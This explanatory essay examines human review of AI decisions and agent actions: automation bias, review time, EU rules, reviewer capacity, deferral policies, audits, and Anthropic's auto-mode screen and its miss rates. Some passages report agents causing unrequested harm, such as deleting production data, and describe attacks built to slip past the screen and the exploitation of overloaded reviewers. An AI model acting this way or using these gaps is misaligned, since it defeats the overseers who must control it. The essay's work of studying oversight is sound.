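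An AI's answer can also change how hard people look. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes an eye-tracking study in which readers' median sensitivity, the share of cancers they detected, fell from 71% to 39% when the AI missed the cancer. Readers also looked at these cases less. A reader who searched the image before seeing the AI's answer might have found the cancer.

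In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos compared several designs meant to make people think before relying on an AI's advice, including one that required them to answer before seeing the AI's answer. As a group, these designs led people to follow wrong advice less often than when they saw the advice and an explanation straight away. But people gave the lowest ratings to the designs that reduced this error most.

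Fogliato and colleagues (2022), in *Who Goes First?*, asked veterinary radiologists to read X-rays with advice from an AI. Those who recorded a provisional answer before seeing the advice agreed with it less often, whether it was right or wrong, and found it less useful, but they did not take longer. Answering first apparently made them more independent, but not better at telling good advice from bad.

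Making a judgment before seeing the AI's output will take longer when the AI does work that a person would need hours to repeat. A radiologist can read a scan before opening the AI's rating, and a benefits officer can read a claim before seeing a risk score, but a developer can't sensibly write the code herself before reading the agent's version. She could instead write down which files the change should touch and what it should do, then compare the agent's work with that. EDPS suggests asking reviewers to decide before they see the AI's output when the task isn't urgent.

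A second reviewer who sees the first reviewer's decision may also anchor on it. EDPS therefore distinguishes reviewing in sequence, where the second reviewer checks the first one's decision, from reviewing in parallel, where neither knows what the other decided.

Working through cases may also preserve the skill that oversight requires. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reports a study of doctors who had begun to use AI routinely in colonoscopies. In examinations without AI, they found adenomas, which are growths that can become cancerous, 28.4% of the time before routine use began and 22.4% of the time afterwards. This was only a before-and-after comparison, and other researchers have disputed whether the AI caused the fall.

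In *The Institutional Window*, Bauer (2026) calculates that software professionals must work through 75% of cases themselves to keep their skill constant, assuming that the AI fails in 30% of cases. For radiologists, he assumes a 10% failure rate and gets 92%. The share rises as failures become rarer because, in his model, people learn only from failures. This assumption is too pessimistic, since a radiologist who reads a scan first can also learn when the AI confirms her answer. The exact percentages therefore mean little, but people do need some practice at the work they check.

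### Interruptions

Prompts often arrive while people are busy with something else. *More Harm Than Good?* (Jenkins, Anderson and colleagues, 2016) found that people ignored security messages much more often in the middle of another task than during a natural pause, such as just after a video. When a message appeared while they were copying a confirmation code, 87% ignored it.

Interruptions can also harm the task being interrupted. Bailey and Konstan (2006), in *On the need for attention-aware systems*, found that people interrupted in the middle of a task took 3% to 27% longer than those interrupted between tasks and made twice as many errors.

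Neither experiment involved AI agents, but both suggest that an agent should hold its less urgent questions until the user reaches a break. It could work on another part of the task in the meantime. But the questions could pile up, and someone who returns from lunch to 40 of them may approve them all at once. An action that can't be undone should wait for an answer, however long the user takes.

### How many seconds are enough?

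The EDPS says organizations should give reviewers "appropriate and sufficient time", but gives no figure. It explains that the time reviewers need depends on the judgement they have to make. For example, confirming that a photo shows someone driving is quicker than deciding whether the driver is breaking the law.

An employer could find out how long a review needs by giving reviewers cases with known errors, varying the time allowed, and seeing when more time stops raising the share of errors they catch. That time also limits how many cases each reviewer can handle. If a careful review takes six minutes, someone who reviews for six hours a day can handle 60 cases. An employer that assigns her 300 leaves her 72 seconds for each, even if its policy requires careful oversight.

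In an extreme case, the news organization ProPublica reported in 2023 that doctors at the American health insurer Cigna had refused more than 300,000 requests for payment over two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Software had first flagged claims in which the treatment didn't match a diagnosis on the insurer's list. The refusals took about 100 hours of doctors' time in total. At five minutes each, they would have taken 25,000 hours.

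Cigna called the reporting biased and incomplete. It said the process sped up payment for routine procedures and didn't deny anyone care, because it took place after treatment. It's true that a review after treatment can't block that treatment, but patients could still end up with a bill. Cigna's response also doesn't explain what a doctor could have checked in 1.2 seconds. If the software's rule was accurate, the doctors may have had little to add, but their approval still wasn't a safeguard.

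Reviewers in other jobs face similar pressure. EDPS reports that social media moderators have to judge flagged posts within seconds. In Poland, staff at public employment offices could change the category an algorithm gave a job seeker, but they were overworked, and some managers discouraged or prohibited changes.

### What does it mean when reviews get faster?

Suppose a reviewer approves 97% of items in both January and June, but her average time per item falls from 40 seconds to 8. She may have stopped reading the items, and because her approval rate is unchanged, the drop in time may be the only visible warning.

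But a reviewer who has become more skilled could produce the same figures. RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023) notes that both inexperienced and experienced readers in the mammography experiment spent less time per image as the session went on. They may have been getting used to the software or relying more on its suggestions.

How a reviewer divides her time is more informative than her average time per item. Someone who spends 5 seconds on each of 95 routine items and 105 seconds on each of 5 unusual ones averages 10 seconds, as does someone who spends 10 seconds on every item. The first is probably noticing which items need attention, while the second may be clicking through at a steady pace. Planted errors would be a better test, because a skilled reviewer should catch as many as before.

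High agreement with an AI is as ambiguous as a high approval rate. An outside audit found that Spanish police followed the recommendations of VioGén, a system that assesses the risk of domestic violence, in 95% of cases.

Timing data are most useful for ruling out a careful review. Most people need about two minutes to read 500 words, so an officer who approves a file of that length in five seconds hasn't read it. A longer time is much weaker evidence that she did, because she may have had the file open while she was on the phone. If an employer required at least two minutes per file, some reviewers would wait without reading. Forced delays also didn't stop people from missing rare targets in the search experiments.

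Review time can be reduced without making decisions worse. MASAI, a Swedish trial with 105,934 women, compared standard screening, in which two radiologists read each mammogram, with AI-supported screening. Sánchez reports that AI support reduced the reading workload by 44%, while detected cancers rose from 5.0 to 6.4 per 1,000 women. Cancers that appeared between screenings were no more common with AI support, so the rise in detections did not come with more missed cancers.

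The saving came mainly from having one radiologist instead of two read most of the images, so the trial doesn't show that each radiologist could safely read faster. In *Impact of artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening with mammography*, AI support made no significant difference to the time per mammogram.

### What do EU rules require?

The AI Act covers review before, during and after an AI system's decision takes effect. The European Commission's *Article 14* requires providers to design high-risk systems so that overseers can disregard an output, stop the system while it is running, and reverse its decisions. Overseers must also be able to understand the system's limits and remain aware of automation bias. Oversight measures must suit the system's risks, its autonomy and the context in which people use it.

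The article sets no minimum review time or maximum caseload, and it doesn't specify whether the person or the AI should answer first. The only number it sets is for systems that identify people remotely from biometric data, such as their faces. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. This requirement doesn't apply to police, migration, border or asylum authorities if it is considered disproportionate under EU or national law.

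Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, generally prohibits organizations from relying on automation alone for decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. It makes exceptions where a contract requires automation, a law allows it or the person has explicitly agreed to it. The article sets no minimum time for human review, so it is hard to say whether a refusal is any less automated when an official approves it in two seconds.

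Under guidelines that European data protection authorities endorsed in 2018, human review must be more than a token gesture, and the reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision. In its 2025 paper, the EDPS argues that if someone accepts an output mainly because a system produced it, the process is in effect automated. But the EDPS states that the paper offers no legal interpretation, so its advice on time is not a legal standard.

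Most of the high-risk duties in the AI Act don't apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amendment postponed them six days before that date, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* now gives 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the act's Annex III, which include deciding who is eligible for public benefits. For AI built into regulated products such as medical devices, the date is 2 August 2028.

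Article 22 already applies, but it may change. The European Commission proposed rewriting it, and EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objected that the new version would no longer be a prohibition with limited exceptions. EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) found that the member states' early compromise text appeared to drop the change. The member states agreed their negotiating position on 21 October 2026 (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* reports that talks will begin once the European Parliament agrees its own position.

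## How many decisions should people review, and which ones?

EU law sets no maximum caseload, so each organization has to decide what share of an AI system's actions to send to a person, known as the escalation rate. With a higher rate, more of the dangerous actions reach someone who can stop them, but that person also has more requests to read. Someone who could read five requests a day carefully may, with 500, be approving them without reading by the time a dangerous one arrives. In *Oversight Has a Capacity*, Turan (2026) uses a simulation to work out when extra review starts to do harm.

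### A reviewer with limited capacity

The simulated reviewer makes no mistakes during her first C reviews. After that, each further review lowers her reliability, meaning the chance that she stops a dangerous action, by two percentage points until it reaches 20%:

reliability at review n = 1 − 0.02 × (n − C), but never more than 1 or less than 0.2

If C is 25, her reliability is 60% at the 45th review and 20% from the 65th onwards.

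A reviewer oversees a coding agent that proposes 125 actions, 83 of them dangerous. A program gives each action a risk score, sends the actions that score above a threshold to the reviewer and lets the rest run. A dangerous action can get through if the program doesn't send it to the reviewer or if the reviewer misses it. Turan tried many thresholds and found the best one for each of three levels of reviewer capacity.

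| Capacity (C) | Best escalation rate | Dangerous actions let through at that rate | Dangerous actions let through if she reviews everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

Reviewing everything does worse because it adds the actions that looked least risky, and each harmless action she reviews makes her less reliable on the dangerous ones after it. The damage therefore depends on the order of the queue. If all 83 dangerous actions came first, she would approve only 37% of them according to the formula, even if she then reviewed everything else. Someone auditing a log can put the most suspicious entries first, but permission prompts arrive in the order the agent works. Anyone who wants a harmful action approved could also exploit an overloaded reviewer, which is another reason to keep her queue short.

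### What would a study of real reviewers have to measure?

The simulation involved no human reviewers. Turan assumed that reliability declines and chose how fast and how far, so the finding that too much review can backfire follows from those assumptions. Turan acknowledges this and calls for a study with human participants.

The 125 actions are also unusual. Turan alone labelled them and deliberately included many hard cases, so two-thirds count as dangerous. For 52 of the 83 dangerous actions, such as discarding work that exists nowhere else, the label means only that a person should approve the action first. A reviewer might rightly approve some of these, but the simulation would count each approval as a miss.

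Dangerous actions are much rarer in ordinary work, so it matters more which actions people review. Suppose an agent proposes 1,000 actions, 10 of them dangerous, to a reviewer with a capacity of 25. If she reviews all of them and the dangerous ones are spread evenly, she catches 2.4 of the 10, according to the formula. If a program sends her only 50 actions, including 8 of the dangerous ones, she catches 7. If it picks the 50 at random, she catches fewer than one. In this example, reviewing 50 actions is safer than reviewing all 1,000 only if the 50 include at least three of the dangerous ones.

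To measure the decline instead of assuming it, researchers would have to plant several dangerous actions at random positions in each reviewer's queue and record how many of these she stops, as well as how many harmless actions she stops. They would also have to vary the pace, to separate the effect of the number of reviews from that of the hours worked, and test how much of her reliability a break restores. Her starting reliability also matters, because the simulated reviewer begins at 100%, whereas Anthropic's testers stopped only about 17% of planted commands even early in a session. Reviewers may also differ so much that no single value of C would suit them all.

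### Which cases are worth a person's time?

Sending people the riskiest cases sounds sensible, but a review is useful only if the reviewer can improve the outcome. A better guide is the expected benefit:

benefit of a review = chance that the action is wrong × chance that she catches the error × loss avoided − cost of the review

The cost includes her time, the delay and any harmless actions she wrongly stops. The table shows the formula's results for three invented actions, before subtracting the cost.

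| Action | Chance it is wrong | Loss if wrong | Chance she catches the error | Expected loss without review | Loss that review prevents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rename a variable | 10% | $20 | 60% | $2 | $1.20 |
| Run a script she can't read | 5% | $10,000 | 5% | $500 | $25 |
| Delete an old database table | 1% | $30,000 | 80% | $300 | $240 |

Reviewing the decision about the database table prevents the most damage, even though the variable is the most likely to go wrong and the script has the largest expected loss. Showing her the script's contents or running it in an isolated environment would be better than asking her to approve it blindly.

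An extra review makes a reviewer who is already past her capacity less reliable on later ones. Suppose 20 more reviews follow, and each would prevent an expected loss of $100 if she were fully reliable. In Turan's model, the extra review lowers her reliability by two percentage points on all 20, which costs 20 × 0.02 × $100 = $40. The extra review is worthwhile only if it saves more than $40 plus the cost of her time. Turan likewise suggests choosing cases by the expected benefit of review, given how much attention the reviewer has left.

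People may disagree about what counts as risky. Turan had a language model label the 125 actions three times, playing a cautious reviewer, a pragmatic one and one who follows rules strictly. Their agreement was moderate, with a Fleiss' kappa (κ) of 0.52, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is complete agreement. The pragmatic reviewer called 87 actions safe and the cautious reviewer only 45. Because these simulated reviewers were instructed to differ, the results don't show how much real people would disagree. But an organization that hasn't settled how much risk it accepts can't tell whether its reviewers are missing dangers or tolerating more risk than their managers would.

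### Giving people the cases the AI is unsure about

Estimating the benefit of review for every arrangement would take an enormous number of experiments. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2026), in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, propose a shortcut for tasks with two possible answers, such as whether a statement is true. The AI gives a probability x that the statement is true. Its probabilities must be calibrated, meaning that 70% of the statements it rates at 70% are true. If the organization accepts the more likely answer, it will be right with probability x or 1 − x, whichever is larger.

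The researchers then measure V(x), the probability that a person who sees the AI's figure gets the answer right. This one curve is what economists call a sufficient statistic, because it contains everything about people's behavior that the organization needs for choosing a policy. It doesn't have to know whether people err because they are lazy, overconfident or suspicious of AI. In the simplest case, the rule is to send a case to a person when:

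V(x) > the larger of x and 1 − x

The estimate of the curve comes from 1,501 people who each judged 30 statements with the help of GPT-4o's probabilities. When the AI gave a probability of 50%, people were right 62% of the time, so their judgement helped. But they did worse than the AI whenever it was fairly confident. The best policy was to give people the statements that the AI rated between 33% and 69% and automate the rest.

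A second experiment compared this policy with several others. The times in the table are averages over all statements, including those no person saw.

| Policy | Correct answers | Human time per statement |
|---|---|---|
| People judge everything without the AI's figure | 68.9% | 48 seconds |
| People judge everything and see the AI's figure | 72.3% | 45 seconds |
| AI judges everything | 73.3% | None |
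| People judge uncertain cases and see the AI's figure | 74.9% | 20 seconds |
| People judge uncertain cases without the AI's figure | 74.7% | 16 seconds |

Selecting which cases people reviewed improved accuracy and cut their work by more than half. This is good evidence that reviewing more cases can make decisions worse even if nobody gets tired. People overruled the AI on cases where it was usually right, mainly because they trusted their own information too much. Of the statements they called definitely false, 29% were true.

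The advantage over full automation was only 1.6 percentage points, and it may not last. When Agarwal and colleagues repeated the calculation with probabilities from a newer model, GPT-5.6 Sol, the best policy still sent some statements to people, but the people added almost nothing to the accuracy. This estimate assumes that people would respond to a probability from the new model as they did to the same probability from GPT-4o.

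The cut-offs of 33% and 69% wouldn't suit a coding agent, because the experiment treated both kinds of mistake as equally bad. Suppose an AI estimates a 2% chance that a command is dangerous. Allowing such commands would be right 98% of the time, so a rule that maximizes accuracy would probably never send them to a person. But if the danger is the loss of a production database, a 2% chance could easily justify a review. The same method can minimize expected losses instead of errors, but someone would have to measure how people's decisions affect those losses.

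The shortcut also assumes that the curve stays the same whichever cases people receive. It predicted the second experiment's results to within 1.6 percentage points, but participants judged at most 40 statements after their practice round and learned the right answer after each one. If reviewers become less reliable over hundreds of cases, as in Turan's model, V would also depend on how many cases they had already seen.

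### Should the AI take over when the reviewer tires?

In research on learning to defer, developers train a system both to answer cases and to decide which to pass to a person. The usual rule is to pass a case to the person if they are more likely than the AI to get it right. If the person's accuracy changes over the day, the rule has to change too, and computer scientists have tried to account for this.

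*Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that counts the cases it has passed to a simulated human expert. The expert's accuracy improves at first, then falls as her workload grows. In one example, it starts at 80%, reaches 95% and then falls towards 50%. The system must also keep her share of the work within set limits. It learned to save her for harder cases while she was fresh, and it was more accurate than methods that assumed her performance was constant. This shows that a system can exploit such a decline, but it isn't evidence that real reviewers decline this way, because the researchers built the fatigue into the test and let the expert recover only between sessions.

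A count of cases is of little use if some people tire faster than others. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) instead uses the expert's recent record of right and wrong answers. Its experts were also simulated, though in one test the changes in accuracy came from real people who had labelled images. The method was more accurate than one that ignored time.

Mou and colleagues support their claim that real accuracy drifts with the results of nine people who had passed attention checks but whose accuracy fell by more than 10 percentage points in the second half of their session. They picked these nine because of the decline, so the results don't show how common it is. They also cite a mammography workshop with 197 radiologists, whose specificity, the share of healthy cases they correctly cleared, fell from 82.7% in the early morning to 71.7% in the late morning.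 This drop means more false alarms, so it isn't evidence that radiologists had started to approve everything. A comparison between times of day also can't establish that fatigue was the cause.

Permission prompts rarely provide the record this method requires, because nobody finds out whether most approvals were right. Sentinel items, which are deliberately planted errors, could supply some of it. An employer could then send a reviewer fewer cases when she starts to miss them, without needing to know whether she is tired, bored or distracted.

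### Two AI systems with nearly the same accuracy

How much review an AI system needs also depends on whether reviewers can tell which of its answers are likely to be wrong. Suppose two systems are each wrong in 20 cases out of 100. If all of one system's errors are among the 25 cases it was least confident about, reviewing those 25 could catch every error. If the other system's confidence is unrelated to its errors, its 25 least confident cases would include only about five errors.

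In *READY or Not*, Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026) found a real difference of this sort. They tested 16 AI systems on 750 questions about patient records, such as whether a patient in intensive care developed a kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. Each system gave an answer and a confidence rating. The researchers then looked for the cheapest rule for choosing which cases to send to a clinician while getting at least 76% of the final answers right.

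| AI system | Correct without review | Share of cases needing human review |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 72.8% | 39.2% |
| Sonnet 5 | 72.5% | 29.6% |

The slightly less accurate system needed about a quarter less review, probably because its confidence better predicted its mistakes. A company that chose by accuracy alone would have picked the system that takes up more of its clinicians' time.

The exact percentages depend on an assumption about how often clinicians would be right, because no clinicians actually reviewed the cases. The less accurate clinicians are, the more cases they have to review to reach the target. The percentages also include a margin for chance, because the results had to hold up statistically on cases the researchers hadn't used to choose the rule. For example, if clinicians were right 90% of the time, reviewing even a random 19% of GPT-5.4's cases would bring its average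 to 76%. A 76% target still leaves almost a quarter of the answers wrong, which many hospitals would find unacceptable.

### Approving a plan instead of each action

A person who approves an AI system's plan makes one decision instead of what might be a hundred decisions about individual actions. She can also see how the steps fit together, which helps her notice actions that are harmless alone but dangerous in combination.

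The timing of agents' mistakes gives some support to this approach. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) analyzed 95 failed runs by teams of AI agents and looked for the earliest error that led to each failure. Half of these errors occurred in the first 18% of the run. Most were bad decisions or invented facts, and they typically stayed hidden for much of the remaining run.

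But an early mistake isn't necessarily visible in a plan. Only 37 of the 95 errors arose while someone was defining the task or an agent was deciding what to do, and agents can make such decisions after work has begun. Another 34 arose as agents carried out a step, and the remaining 24 when they interpreted results, checked their work, recovered from problems or finished the task. Approving a plan in advance would probably have prevented well under half of these failures.

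Checks during the work may also catch errors. In 72% of the runs, something in the record contradicted the error before the run failed, and in 88% of those runs no agent acted on it. Wang and colleagues conclude that an independent check of this unused evidence would reach most failures. That may be too optimistic, because they examined only failed runs. If successful runs also contain many apparent contradictions, a checker that flagged them all would raise many false alarms. Another limitation is that a language model did the detailed annotation. Most of the tasks also involved answering questions, so the proportions may differ for agents that write code.

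Plans work best when the agent has to ask again before departing from them. Otherwise, a user may approve a plan to edit three files and find that the agent has changed thirty.

### What can random audits find?

An agent can follow an acceptable plan, produce an acceptable result and still do the work wrongly. *The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026) describes an agent that had to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a light on and off. It should have calculated an average for each fly and then averaged the group, but it used one fly to represent all of them. That fly happened to move at close to average speed, so the answer fell within the permitted margin. Researchers discovered the mistake only when they examined how the agent had reached its answer.

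Such an examination can take a long time. Passi and Singh mention a team of five AI agents that exchanged 90 messages to answer a trivia question about the birthplaces of American presidents. The 7,230-word log would take most people about half an hour to read. An organization can't spend that long on every task, so it has to choose a sample.

A small random sample is a poor way to catch individual errors. If 10 of 1,000 tasks contain a serious error and an auditor checks 50 at random, the sample has about a 40% chance of including at least one of the 10. But random audits can estimate how often the system goes wrong, including in work that looked safe. If the auditor checks 300 random tasks perfectly and finds no errors, the true error rate is probably below 1%.

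If the auditor herself makes mistakes, the estimate can be badly wrong. Suppose she marks 5% of outputs as errors. The true rate follows from her own catch and false-alarm rates:

true error rate = (share she marks as errors − false-alarm rate) / (catch rate − false-alarm rate)

If a reviewer marks 5% of outputs as wrong, and she catches 60% of errors and wrongly marks 3% of correct outputs, the true error rate is about 3.5%. If she catches the same share of errors but never marks a correct output as wrong, it is about 8.3%. The 2026 paper *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* explains more generally that one person's verdict on each output usually can't establish a system's accuracy if her reliability is unknown. An organization can estimate that reliability by having experts settle a set of cases and comparing her verdicts with theirs.

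Audits should include cases that an automated screen has passed, because otherwise nobody will discover what the screen misses. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulates this for an American food assistance program. In the simulation, when the AI flagged only 60% of the errors it could have detected, 17 jurisdictions met their target by reviewing flagged cases alone, and 25 met it when ordinary reviews of unflagged cases were added. The added reviews help because they give the program a way to find errors that doesn't depend on the AI's detection rate.

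### Screening every action automatically

An automated screen can check every action without fatigue and leave only the exceptions to a person. An engineer at the self-driving company Nuro built such a tool before Claude Code's auto mode existed. A small model approved the routine 90% of actions and sent anything sensitive to a person, according to *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), an article Anthropic published about its customers.

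Auto mode involves people less often. When its screen blocks an action, the agent usually looks for a safer way to continue or asks the user. If the screen blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in one session, Claude Code returns to manual approval. Repeated blocks are a sensible reason to involve someone, because they suggest that the task is unusual or that the agent and the screen interpret the user's request differently. But the user then has to approve individual actions again, a kind of review that Anthropic's testers did badly. The fallback also can't help when the screen misses a danger, because only blocks trigger it.

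Screens miss some dangers. Auto mode let through 11% of the planted commands in Anthropic's experiment. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, tested it with artificial attacks designed to get past it. Anthropic then gave the screen more information about the environment it protects, and its miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. The improvement extended to attacks that Anthropic had never seen, where the new version caught about half of those the earlier version had missed. The miss rate in real use could be higher or lower, because ordinary mistakes differ from deliberate attacks.

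An organization also needs to know how often a screen blocks harmless actions, which Anthropic's post doesn't report. The software company Gusto found at least one block in about 10% of its sessions. Vorwerck presents this as evidence that the screen is useful, but the figure doesn't show how many of the blocks were justified.

### Was auto mode safer in real use?

Anthropic also compared auto mode with manual approval in real sessions from May and June 2026. It used sessions that its safety systems had flagged, from accounts that allow Anthropic to use their data. A model rated how much harm the agent had done and whether the user had asked for it. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a production database, occurred in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with auto mode.

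The manual and auto mode sessions may not be comparable. Anthropic doesn't mention assigning sessions to a mode at random, and auto mode wasn't yet the default, so people had chosen it. Some users switch back to manual approval for dangerous work. Vorwerck quotes a Gusto engineer who does this when Claude Code can change production systems, and Anthropic recommends manual review for such high-stakes changes. Manual sessions may therefore have contained more serious harm simply because more of them gave the agent a chance to cause it. Anthropic reports that the gap held at every level of severity, which makes this less likely to be the whole explanation but doesn't rule it out.

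The reported percentages also cover only flagged sessions, and the post doesn't include the share of sessions flagged in each mode, so we can't tell which mode is safer overall. Suppose there were 10,000 sessions of each kind, and the safety systems flagged 100 manual sessions and 300 auto mode sessions. The percentages would then mean about six seriously harmful sessions with manual approval and seven with auto mode, making auto mode slightly worse overall even though it looks much safer among flagged sessions. Auto mode's real advantage could just as well be larger than the percentages suggest.

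One difference probably biases the comparison against auto mode. Vorwerck reports that Claude works nine times longer between interruptions in auto mode than under the previous default. If auto mode sessions contain more actions, they also contain more opportunities for harm, so a lower rate of harm per session would understate auto mode's advantage per action.

The comparison is weak evidence that auto mode is safer in real use, though it agrees with the experiment, in which the screen and the testers were given the same commands. Anthropic could get a much better answer by randomly choosing which mode new users start in. Graders who don't know which mode each person used would then count serious harm per completed task among all of those users.

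### Will people lose the skill to review?

If people review less, they may become worse at the reviews that remain. Bauer's model gives the smallest share of cases that people must work through themselves to keep their skill constant:

h_min = γ / (φπ + γ)

Here π is how often the AI fails. The formula follows if people gain skill at a rate of φπ on the cases they work through and lose it at a rate of γ on the cases they leave to the AI. Bauer's figure of 75% for software comes from this formula, with an AI that fails in 30% of cases. With the same values for γ and φ, people would have to do about 99% of the work themselves if the AI failed in 1% of cases, which would leave little reason to use it.

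If people learned equally from every case, not just the AI's failures, φ would replace φπ, and the required share for software would be about 47% however reliable the AI was. Bauer also chose the values to match published figures rather than estimating them from data on how people learn.

The objection is still serious, but it is a weak argument for keeping a prompt on every action. Bauer points out that people build skill by working through cases rather than approving them. A developer who presses "approve" a hundred times a day gets little practice at spotting a dangerous script. She would probably learn more from investigating five difficult cases and getting feedback on them. An employer that cuts the number of prompts could use some of the time it saves for this kind of practice.

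Selecting cases may make practice more valuable, because people would see more cases in which the AI is wrong. But someone who sees only unusual cases may forget what normal work looks like and find it harder to recognize a departure from it. Some random audits would help with this, and would also help measure how well the screen works.

### Who is responsible for what gets through?

Passi and Singh argue that companies often treat users as a safety mechanism without giving them what they need to supervise an agent. They say users must know what the agent can and can't do, be able to observe its work, have control over it, and be able to intervene in time. Companies tend to provide buttons for intervening, which are easier to build than a clear account of what the agent has done. Users may then become "liability sponges", who take the blame for failures they had little chance of preventing.

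Their evidence comes mainly from fieldwork in one biology laboratory, so it illustrates the problem without showing how common it is. But the concern applies to every design discussed here. A user who approves a hundred prompts has formally accepted the risk of each one, even if she couldn't understand half of them. With automated screening, she may be held responsible for an action she never saw. The Gusto engineer accepted this when he told Vorwerck that "you're still responsible for what happens".

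He can at least decide when to turn the screen off and check each action himself. A junior employee whose manager has set the mode for everyone may not have that choice. Passi and Singh recommend that companies deploying agents assign oversight only to people with the time, training and authority to do it, and that the companies secure access to the records they need after a failure.

Dividing responsibility by what each party can control would be fairer. The company that builds a screen can measure and publish how many dangers it misses. The employer can decide which actions need a person and limit how many each reviewer gets. The reviewer can then reasonably answer for the cases that reach her, if the screen shows her what matters and she has time to look.
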